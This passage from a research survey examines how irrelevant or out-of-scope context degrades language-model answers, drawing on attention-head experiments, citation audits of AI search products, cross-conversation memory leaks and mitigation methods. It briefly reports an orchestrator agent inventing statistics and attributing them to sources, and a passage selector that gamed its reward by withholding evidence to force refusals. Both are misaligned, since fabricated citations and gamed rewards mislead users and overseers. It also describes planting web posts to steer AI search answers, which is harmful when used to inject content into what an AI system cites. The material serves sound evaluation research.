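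The high-scoring heads promoted words from the irrelevant text, but what they took from that text had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Their contribution to "Berlin" fell because they now contributed less from the question itself. Competition for attention may explain some of this, since a head's attention shares have to add up to 1. In Llama and Mistral, though, nearly all the attention that moved to the irrelevant text came from a marker at the start of the input, which had contributed almost nothing to the answer. The information at the other positions had probably changed too.

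The intrusion heads seem to be different from the entrainment heads. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share less than one head on average. But 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

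Intrusion heads account for only part of the drop in logit. Replacing the top 20 heads' outputs with the ones they produced without context recovered 18% to 24% of the drop in Llama and Mistral, and 32% to 93% in the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL.

### Blocking about ten heads

A restoration needs a second run without the irrelevant text. Masking doesn't. It stops the chosen heads from attending to the context from the final position, and their attention moves to the remaining tokens. If *P* is what a head takes from the context, *U* is what it takes from everything else, and *a* is the context's share of its attention, the head's output changes by

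−*P* + [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × *U*

With *a* at 20%, the contribution from the context disappears and everything else grows by a quarter.

Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, excluding heads that retrieve answers from gold passages. They then masked the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions (GSM-DC and GSM-IC), questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and questions about medical abstracts (PubMedQA). The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors masking restored.

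| Task | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

In one HotpotQA test, eight extra paragraphs cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking about ten attention heads raised it to 47%. Masking 20 heads helped less because that set included some that also read useful context.

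The average of 57% is probably somewhat too high because it covers only conditions where the distractors had lowered accuracy. For PubMedQA, the recovery was 45% in a stricter comparison limited to conditions with results for all three interventions. With two irrelevant abstracts, masking made no difference in three of the four models.

It is also unclear why the mask helps on these tasks, because it had almost no effect on the simple factual questions used to choose the heads. On those questions, irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 to 1.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, and masking ten heads raised it by less than 0.02. The mask may therefore help on the longer tasks for a reason that the single-fact experiments don't capture.

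The mask also doesn't identify which passages are relevant, so someone has to specify which positions to block. When a prompt contained both a gold passage and an irrelevant one, masking the whole context in a set of 20 heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

The oracle replacement swaps the whole running representation at the final position for the one from a run without distractors, and repeats this for every token the model generates. It therefore requires a clean run, whose answer could be used directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap happens at layer 30 of 32, when the next token is nearly determined, which makes the 97.6% recovery less surprising. The result shows that the damage can still be reversed at that layer, but it doesn't show where the damage began.

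### Steering between training and context

Another group looked for a single control over whether a model answers from its context or its training. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, published in October, used four instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took questions that each model answered correctly alone but got wrong after a false passage. At one layer, they averaged the running representation at the last token with and without the passage, and subtracted one average from the other:

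*v* = mean(without passage) − mean(with passage)

This difference, *v*, is called a steering direction. Adding a multiple of *v* to *h* (*h*′ = *h* + α*v*) while the model processes a new prompt pushes the model towards its training if α is positive and towards the context if α is negative. The researchers chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions.

On questions with altered passages, steering the models towards what they learned in training raised the share of answers from training from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B and from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. A steering direction found on one set of conflicts also worked on others, though unevenly. In Llama, it raised that share from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another.

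Lou and colleagues then steered the models towards the context on tasks involving retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit instructions. Most scores rose by a few points. Llama's largest gain, from 62% to 82%, was on RGB, a test that uses deliberately false passages and counts the false answer as correct. This gain means the steered model repeated misinformation more often, which users seldom want.

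The direction may partly represent the mere presence of context. Directions calculated from irrelevant or accurate passages steered less strongly but were similar to the one from false passages, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90 (1 means identical). When there was no conflict, Llama no longer answered correctly on between 2% and 19% of the questions it had got right before the same adjustments, depending on the questions and the direction of steering.

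The direction is hard to use against cross-context interference mainly because it separates context from training but doesn't separate context that applies to the question from context that doesn't. Steering an assistant towards its context would push it towards client B's contract as well as client A's. Steering it towards its training wouldn't help either, since neither notice period was in the training data.

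### From small models to real assistants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because the experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for closed models. Lou and colleagues did test four larger models and saw mostly the same steering trend. Kukreja and colleagues tried the oracle replacement on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but only for the first token of the answer, and they report no masking results for either model.

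The prompts are also short. In the experiments that traced the intrusion pathway, the longest irrelevant text was 300 tokens, and the damage stopped growing at about 50 tokens. Many of the distractors in *NoisyBench* were longer than 12,000 tokens. With that much text, a model may also have trouble finding the right passage, and a prompt like "The capital of Germany is" can't test for that.

Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a distractor enters the reasoning early, it becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and blocking the original passage may come too late. Liu and Chu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so they didn't test this. Kukreja and colleagues tested step-by-step answers to arithmetic problems, where masking ten heads raised accuracy from 38% to 51% in Mistral-7B and from 47% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B.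 However, neither is a reasoning model.

Even in small models, the names given to heads may suggest more than the experiments establish. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B needed for adding and subtracting times. Removing them damaged the answers, and restoring the most important one repaired most of the damage, so that head seemed to select the operation. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the addition answer more likely, but the increase was even larger in a control where the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head was therefore carrying something broader about the prompt than the choice of operation. Similarly, an intrusion head is defined by a drop in its support for the right answer when irrelevant text is present, but it may also have other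 functions that short factual questions don't require.

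## What do audits of deployed products show?

Audits of deployed AI products regularly find statements that the cited sources don't support. These audits can rarely show whether other material in the context caused the errors, because an outside auditor sees only the question, the answer and its links.

### What an outsider can't see

The hidden part of the context includes the system message, any saved memories, and the passages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on how web pages get into AI answers, points out that measuring a source's contribution would ideally require comparing answers with and without it. An auditor can't do this with a commercial product because nobody outside the company can remove a single page from the product's search results.

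Repeating the question is a poor substitute because the sources change from run to run. Martinez cites a 45-day study of four AI search engines by Schulte and colleagues, in which two runs shared only about 34% to 42% of their combined sources. Runs on the same day differed about as much as runs on different days.

Auditors therefore check each statement against the cited pages. In the example of the two contracts, this would catch the wrong notice period but not show where it came from, and it could miss the wrong end date. So an audit's error rate can be higher or lower than the rate of interference.

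### Nine search and research products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions. Four were the search modes of GPT-5, Perplexity, You.com and Bing Copilot. The other five were modes that work for longer, mostly "deep research" tools that search repeatedly and write a long report. Of the questions, 168 were about public debates, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

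Browser scripts collected each answer with its citations and links. GPT-5 then split the answers into statements and judged which sources supported each one. Let *Cᵢⱼ* be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and *Fᵢⱼ* be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Then

citation accuracy = Σ *CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ* / Σ *Cᵢⱼ*

If an answer has seven citations and four of them link to a page that supports the cited statement, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. A separate measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. A statement that cites the wrong page lowers citation accuracy but doesn't count as unsupported if another listed page supports it.

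| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The other three search modes had citation accuracies of 40% to 68%. The paper gives the overall range as 40% to 80%, which leaves out GPT-5's web search. It also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another.

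The figures for Perplexity's deep research mode are hard to reconcile. An average answer had about 30 statements, of which about 7 counted as relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, only about one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Yet the average answer had about six citations, and 58% of citations led to a supporting page. For both figures to be right, most of those pages would have to support statements the judge considered irrelevant.

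The judge also introduces error, since its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels in 100 checks. The software couldn't read about 15% of the linked pages, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. The audit is good evidence that these products often cited poorly in 2025, but the exact rates are doubtful.

### 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews

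In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found far fewer unsupported claims in the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. Each search used a fresh browser profile without cookies or history, so interference from earlier searches is unlikely to have caused the errors.

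The researchers downloaded the pages each overview cited and used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into individual claims. The model then compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The sources support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
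| Ambiguous | The sources disagree | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another source has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the sources describe a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source mentions it | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues report as unsupported. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels, so the model seems to have compared claims with pages well. A bigger problem is that the researchers left out social media and video sites, and 5,658 of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

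Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, often hours or days later. Fewer than half of the claims about climate, a category dominated by weather searches, passed the check. Google may have reported the temperature correctly from a live feed, while the saved page showed a later reading.

The claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end is the most relevant to interference. One source mentioned 10:30 p.m., but for the 2025 ceremony. The model may have carried over that time, which is out of scope for a question about 2026. Or it may have validly inferred the time using another source, which gave the ceremony's usual length as three and a half hours. Either way, the audit counted the claim as supported. The 89% of claims that passed could therefore include some cases of interference, and the 11% that failed include many errors with other causes.

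This audit and *DeepTRACE* tested different products and questions, and a short overview of a trending topic is easier to support than a long report on a disputed one. The difference between this audit's 11.0% and the 12.5% to 97.5% in *DeepTRACE* therefore isn't evidence that AI search improved between 2025 and 2026.

Citation audits also cannot assess answers that cite no sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 (9.4%) cited nothing. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones.

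### News answers

Journalists can spot problems that comparing an answer with its cited page would miss, such as a lack of context. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) describes a test it ran with the BBC in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

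At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. In the BBC's own ratings, the rate fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, though the method changed somewhat between rounds.

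Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the assistants to use unsuitable pages or to credit a broadcaster with something it hadn't reported. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact. It credited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

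The questions that assistants answered worst were often about changing events. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Old articles may explain some of these errors, since a death toll that was accurate when published can later be out of date. The ratings don't record which article an assistant used, so they can't confirm this.

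Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, when it was more than a year out of date. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a smaller test that followed in August. NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. That result provides little evidence about interference, because the falsehood was in the question and not in other material in the context.

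### Tracing errors inside open systems

Researchers can examine an open-source system much more closely, because they can record what each part receives and writes. In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*) did this with three deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Each agent sees mainly what the previous ones passed on.

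The method checks an agent's sentence against that agent's own input and sorts any mistake into one of four types:

- hallucination, when the input doesn't fully support the sentence;
- reliance on uncited input, when the support comes from material that had no citation;
- uncited output, when the input had citations but the sentence has none;
- insufficient citations, when the sentence has citations but not all the ones it needs.

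To trace an error in the final report, the researchers first check the orchestrator's sentence. If it passes, they find the passages it drew on and check the agent that wrote them, continuing until they find a mistake or reach the original web page. The table shows the results for AI-Q on 20 research tasks.

| Agent | Its own sentences with a mistake | Errors in the final report traced to it |
|---|---|---|
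| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

About 30% of the orchestrator's errors in the final report were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them.

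The orchestrator's 84.7% is the share of errors in which it made the last mistake. The search works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds, so earlier agents may have made others. For example, if a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The judge was GPT-5-mini, which gave the same label as human annotators for 38 of 50 sentences.

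This study comes closer to explaining why a statement is unsupported than an outside audit can, because it identifies the stage at which the statement lost its support. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on accurately. An auditor who saw only the final report could tell only that the claim was unsupported. But the tracing doesn't show why the searcher made up the claim. It might have mixed up two pages or relied on its training, and someone would have to remove one of the pages and run the searcher again to find out.

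In their one experiment that changed the context, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes with word-for-word extracts from the web pages. The extracts had errors only 3.8% of the time. Across 50 tasks, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. This increase is consistent with faulty notes causing some of the errors, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance.

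### Adding a page to the web

Outsiders can publish a new page for a product to find, though they can't remove one from its search results. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that didn't exist anywhere on the web and wrote posts about it on public sites, using distinctive names, phrases and numbers as markers. Eight of ten AI search products cited the posts within seven days. In the strongest case, 65.7% of later answers contained the markers.

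They also paid a marketing company $14 to publish posts about a made-up research topic. Within an hour, one product cited a post and repeated markers that hadn't appeared in any of its answers before the purchase. Repeated markers are much better evidence of influence than a citation, because a marker that exists only in these posts can hardly have come from anywhere else.

The experiment shows that a single new source can affect a deployed product's answers. Because the concept was invented, there was no correct answer to begin with, so the experiment didn't test whether an irrelevant source would make the product stop giving a correct answer.

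### When memories turn up in the wrong conversation

Public evidence from real use about memory carried over between conversations consists mostly of individual reports. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. Soon afterwards, the programmer Simon Willison gave it a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting of the photo and that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay.

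A model's explanation of its own output isn't reliable evidence, but Willison also got ChatGPT to print the summary of his past chats that it received at the start of each new chat. The summary named the town and described him as a birdwatcher fond of pelicans. The town was in the context and the picture but not in the request, so it most likely came from memory. He didn't repeat the request with memory turned off, which would have been a stronger test.

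Memory also spoiled one of his experiments. He had asked OpenAI's o3 to work out where a photo was taken, then realized that earlier chats available to the model showed he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start again. A correct guess could have come from those chats while appearing to come from the photo.

Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, gives two more examples. While he was planning a piece of fiction, Gemini brought up a fictional country from an older, unrelated project. If he invented the country's name, Gemini couldn't have learned it in training, so the name works like the markers in the web experiment. The second mistake could have cost him money. He had told an assistant to simulate some investments for fun. Almost six months later, when he was planning real ones, the assistant mentioned a stock from the simulation as if he owned it and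 told him how much the stock had gained.

These reports establish that products from at least two companies can bring material from one conversation into another where it doesn't belong. They can't establish how often this happens, because nobody counts the conversations in which memory caused no trouble, and people are more likely to write about a strange result than an ordinary one. Some cases may also go unreported, since a user who would notice their town's name on a sign may never notice a slightly different recommendation. Controlled tests found high leakage rates, but researchers selected those cases to provoke failures, so the rates don't establish how often leakage happens in ordinary use.

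### What companies offer to keep projects apart

Willison wanted memory that stayed within a project, so that a playful woodworking chat wouldn't affect his other work. On August 22, 2025, he added that OpenAI had released this feature as "Project-only memory". Claude's projects are only partly separate by default, because they also use memory from chats outside projects.

Products also differ in how much they show users about their use of memory. In a later post, Willison (2025) explains that Claude searched past chats through visible tool calls, so users could see when it used them, and that the search could be limited to one project. Grush reports that Gemini now shows users less, having largely replaced its list of saved memories with an activity log.

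These descriptions explain how the features are meant to work, but they aren't test results. A user could test the separation by mentioning an invented name in one project and then asking related questions in another, several times with the setting on and several times with it off. If the name appeared only with the setting off, that would be good evidence the separation works for text that is easy to recognize. A habit carried over from the other project, such as counting notice periods in working days, would be harder to detect.

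## What reduces interference, and at what cost?

Most remedies for interference also cause a model to lose some correct answers or ignore some useful context. Developers can change the instructions, filter what enters the context, clean what the system stores, or train the model. Developers with access to a model's internals can also mask attention heads, which restored about half of the lost accuracy in small models.

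### Telling the model to use only what applies

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *MisleadQA*, Wang and colleagues told their six open-weight models to answer only from context that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if that context was missing or contradictory.

| Context | Response | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
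| Out-of-scope only | Lure | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Out-of-scope only | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Out-of-scope only | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Gold only | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | Correct | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Gold and false | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

When models had only an out-of-scope passage, the instruction roughly halved the lure rate, but it also eliminated about three and a half correct answers for every lure it prevented. Those answers relied on knowledge from the models' training, which the instruction prohibited. This would matter little in an assistant for private contracts, but a general one would be unable to use much of what it learned in training.

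The losses with a gold passage are harder to justify, since the passage states the right answer for the right case. The instruction contained several requirements, so the results don't show which of them caused the losses.

The instruction does little to reduce errors from false context. When the only passage was false, the models still gave the lure 69.4% of the time, down from 75.4%. They were following the instruction, because a false passage about the right case applies to the question. When a gold passage contradicted the false one, the models should have abstained but did so less than half the time.

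### Five prompts for using memories

Pulipaka and colleagues compared five prompts for handling saved memories on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-4-Maverick. The first was the ChatGPT-style prompt from their main tests. The second, a permissive prompt, told the model to personalize every reply, and the third, a restrictive one, told it to ignore memories unless the answer strictly required them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the fourth after reading the judges' scoring rules. The fifth came from GEPA, an automatic method in which a model reads sample replies and the judge's reasoning, then revises the prompt to reduce failures.

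The permissive prompt favored using memories, while the restrictive prompt favored suppressing them. The GEPA prompt balanced the two better. For both leakage and deference to the user's beliefs, no other prompt reduced failures without making the model worse at using helpful memories. The prompt based on the scoring rules also did well on leakage, but not on deference.

The GEPA prompt instructs the model to classify each memory as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. This gives the model a way to judge each memory, while the restrictive prompt mostly instructs it to ignore memories. But GEPA produced its prompt using 20 examples of each kind in *PersistBench*, so the prompt may have a smaller advantage on memories unlike those in the test.

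### Filtering memories before the model sees them

A filter can keep a memory out of the context. One common design converts the question and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then includes only memories whose similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this design and also had a separate model choose the memories.

| Failures | No threshold | 60% similarity threshold | Before model-based filter | After model-based filter |
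|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 50% | 0% | 50% | 31% |
| Deference to beliefs | 88% | 14% | | Nearly unchanged |
| Helpful memories not fully used | 20% | 97% | 19% | 27% |

The strict threshold eliminated leakage, but it let through so few memories that it was almost the same as turning memory off. Similarity is also a poor guide to usefulness. A peanut allergy matters to someone planning a birthday party, even if the request never mentions food or health. A memory can also resemble the question and still be irrelevant, like the former partner's words in the case about a distant friend.

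The model-based filter was more selective, removing over a third of the leakage while raising failures to use helpful memories by 8 points. It probably did little to reduce deference because the user's beliefs usually concerned the same subject as the question, so a relevance filter would let them through.

### Choosing how much of a document to include

Filtering documents involves a similar choice, because a few passages may leave out the answer while a whole document brings in more distractors. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, September 2025) describes a method called LDAR that learns how much text to include for a particular model.

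LDAR sorts a document's *N* passages from least to most similar to the question. A small network takes only the similarity scores as input and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, *q_L* and *q_U*. The language model then receives the passages from position *N* × *q_L* to position *N* × *q_U*. With 200 passages and the values 0.70 and 0.95, it would receive passages 140 to 190, which leaves out the ten most similar. During training, the network gets a reward of 1 if the language model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. When the researchers had the network select each passage separately, it selected nearly all of them.

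The tests of LDAR covered long novels, financial statements and academic papers, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The table shows the results for inputs of about 128,000 tokens. The first two columns of figures are averages over three kinds of question that the document could answer. The last two are for questions whose answer was not in the document, which the model should have refused to answer.

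| Passages supplied | Correct, open models | Correct, closed models | Refused, open models | Refused, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar, reranked | 49.3% | 61.2% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Whole document | 41.7% | 73.8% | 49.5% | 58.4% |
| Chosen by LDAR | 60.6% | 79.7% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

LDAR produced the most correct answers. It used about a quarter of the whole document's tokens with open models and half with closed ones. But the models refused less often than with five passages, probably because the extra passages included more text that looked like an answer.

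Shim and colleagues also tried to train LDAR on the unanswerable questions. It learned to supply no passages, or irrelevant ones, because that made the language model refuse to answer. So they trained it only on answerable questions.

LDAR must be trained separately for each language model, using questions with known answers. On two question sets not used in training, the closed models scored only 2 to 4 points higher with LDAR than with the full context. LDAR also uses only similarity scores, so it can't detect that one of two nearly identical clauses belongs to another client.

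Search agents add new documents at every step, and Xue and colleagues found in July 2026 that interference came mainly from the most recently retrieved ones. Hiding older results, which helped some agents in other tests, would leave the recent ones in place. Xue and colleagues use a second model to refine the context before the agent continues, and report that training agents with this step made them more reliable and efficient.

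A model that cleans the context can also make mistakes. In *NoisyBench*, Lee and colleagues tried three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or keep organized notes, and found little improvement. These methods often removed only some of the distracting material and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

### Cleaning shared memory before storage

Developers can also intervene earlier by controlling what a shared assistant stores. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each exchange before it entered shared memory. The rewrite keeps the task, the facts and the useful steps, but removes personal preferences, formatting rules and local definitions. If the model can't cleanly separate what to keep from what to remove, the system stores nothing. The table shows how often a saved exchange harmed a later user's result with and without this rewriting, in tests with GPT-4o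 published in April 2026.

| Type of convention | Slack workspace | eICU database | MIMIC-III database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83% → 0% | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
| Transformation | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
| Procedural | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |
| All types | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |

Cleaning worked much better in Slack because Slack's shared history is conversation. Once the rewrite deletes the sentence that states a convention, little remains for the assistant to copy. The hospital agent's entries also contain database code. Cleaning removes the words "within the past 7 days" from the description, but the code still selects the past 7 days, so the agent can reuse that definition when someone later asks about "recent" tests.

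Cleaning leaves more of the problem in place when the agent relies more heavily on old code. The MIMIC-III database is more complicated than eICU, with 17 tables, and more than half of its questions require combining at least three of them. Writing new code is harder there, so the agent copies more often. That probably explains why cleaning nearly eliminated errors from rounding and similar rules in eICU but left most of them in MIMIC-III.

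A rounding rule may be a single function call that a program could find and remove, but a way of working can shape the entire solution, including the order in which the code combines tables, so deleting one line would not fix it. Yang and colleagues suggest labeling each entry with its source user and task, checking that it applies before using it for another user's request, and writing new code from the cleaned description. Writing new code would give up much of the benefit of storing solutions. The contamination rates don't measure how much useful experience the cleaning removed.

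Separate memories, which some products offer for projects, avoid this contamination but also stop one project from learning from another.

### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues trained two small models from 2024 on 800 questions, each with five passages. In the ordinary versions of the training data, the passages came from search results, with or without reranking. In the hard version, half of the questions had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had only distracting passages. The table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of questions.

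| Training passages | Llama-3.2-3B, no relevant passage | Llama-3.2-3B, relevant passage | Llama-3.1-8B, no relevant passage | Llama-3.1-8B, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.8% | 60.2% | 20.1% | 64.6% |
| Search results | 19.9% | 63.6% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Reranked results | 18.7% | 61.9% | 31.7% | 71.4% |
| Hard distractors | 31.4% | 65.1% | 39.8% | 69.4% |

Training with hard distractors helped most when the test passages didn't contain the answer. But when a relevant passage was present, it left the larger model 2 points less accurate than training on reranked results did.

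Without a relevant passage, a model can only answer correctly from what it already knows. This training therefore teaches it to answer from memory when the context is useless, whereas the instruction in *MisleadQA* is to abstain. Answering from memory suits trivia questions but could do harm with private contracts, where a model trained this way may guess a notice period when it finds only another client's contract.

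### Rewarding useful evidence

Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of training on questions that came with distractors. Supervised training taught a model to reproduce example answers. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. Another also rewarded the model for finding useful evidence. The model quoted or paraphrased this evidence between special markers, and a judge model compared it with a reference.

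The table shows scores with hard negatives, recalculated as ordinary averages over the 11 datasets. The prompt in the second row helps models find information in large collections of text.

| Treatment | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Special prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised training | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
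| Rewards for answers and evidence | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Supervised training made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Training that rewarded correct answers substantially improved the two smaller models but hardly changed the largest.

Rewarding only the answer gives the same credit to a model that found the right passage and one that guessed or remembered the answer, which may also be why such rewards failed to improve citations. Adding the evidence reward raised the average by another 2 to 3 points in all three models, though differences this small could partly reflect chance. The method also needs training examples with known useful evidence, which take more work to produce than examples with only an answer.

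Lee and colleagues report a 306% improvement in the DeepSeek model's harmonic mean. This measure exaggerates the change, as it did for their 80% drop. The ordinary average rose by 58%.

### One agent for each document

In MADAM-RAG, the debate method that Wang and colleagues tested on *RAMDocs* in 2025, separate copies of the model, called agents, each read one document and answer from it. Another copy, the aggregator, then summarizes the answers and explains which seem valid. The agents read this summary and may revise their answers. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

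The table shows accuracy with all the documents in one prompt, then with the debate. FaithEval contains documents with false information, and AmbigDocs contains questions with several valid answers.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs, which mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
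| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The debate helped most against false information. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% with no documents and lower with all of them in one prompt, but the debate made the documents useful. The gains on RAMDocs were much smaller.

The aggregator made answers slightly more precise but caused the model to omit a few more valid answers. The researchers accept this because repeating misinformation could do more harm than leaving out a correct answer. The method also needs more computation, since three rounds with an aggregator take about 20 model calls instead of one when each question has five or six documents.

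### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, take a cheaper approach that measures how strongly the passages disagree before the model answers. A small model lists the *M* candidate answers and scores how much evidence each passage gives for each of them. If a passage gives evidence *eⱼ* for answer *j*, and *S* = Σ*eⱼ* + *M*, then

belief in answer *j* = *eⱼ* / *S*, and ignorance = *M* / *S*

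Suppose one passage gives 8 units of evidence for a 30-day notice period and another gives 8 for 60 days. There are two candidates, so *S* is 10, and each passage has a belief of 0.8 in its own answer and an ignorance of 0.2. The conflict *K* is the product of the two incompatible beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The joint ignorance *h* is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system then calculates

uncertainty = *h* + λ*K*

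With the default λ of 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42, so the system would explain that the sources disagree. It does this for any uncertainty from 0.35 up to 0.65, answers directly below that range, and abstains at 0.65 or above. An older rule that divides the conflict out would give an uncertainty of only 0.11 and a direct answer.

The researchers compared the method with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of search results and tries to fix poor ones. Both used Llama-3-70B to write the answers. On questions with ambiguous or contradictory sources, 45.3% of Corrective RAG's responses contained unsupported or contradicted claims, compared with 34.8% of the new method's. The new method also abstained more often, at 39.2% compared with 25.1%. If abstentions contain no such claims, the rate among the remaining responses was about 60% for Corrective RAG and 57% for the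 new method, so much of the improvement could come from answering less often.

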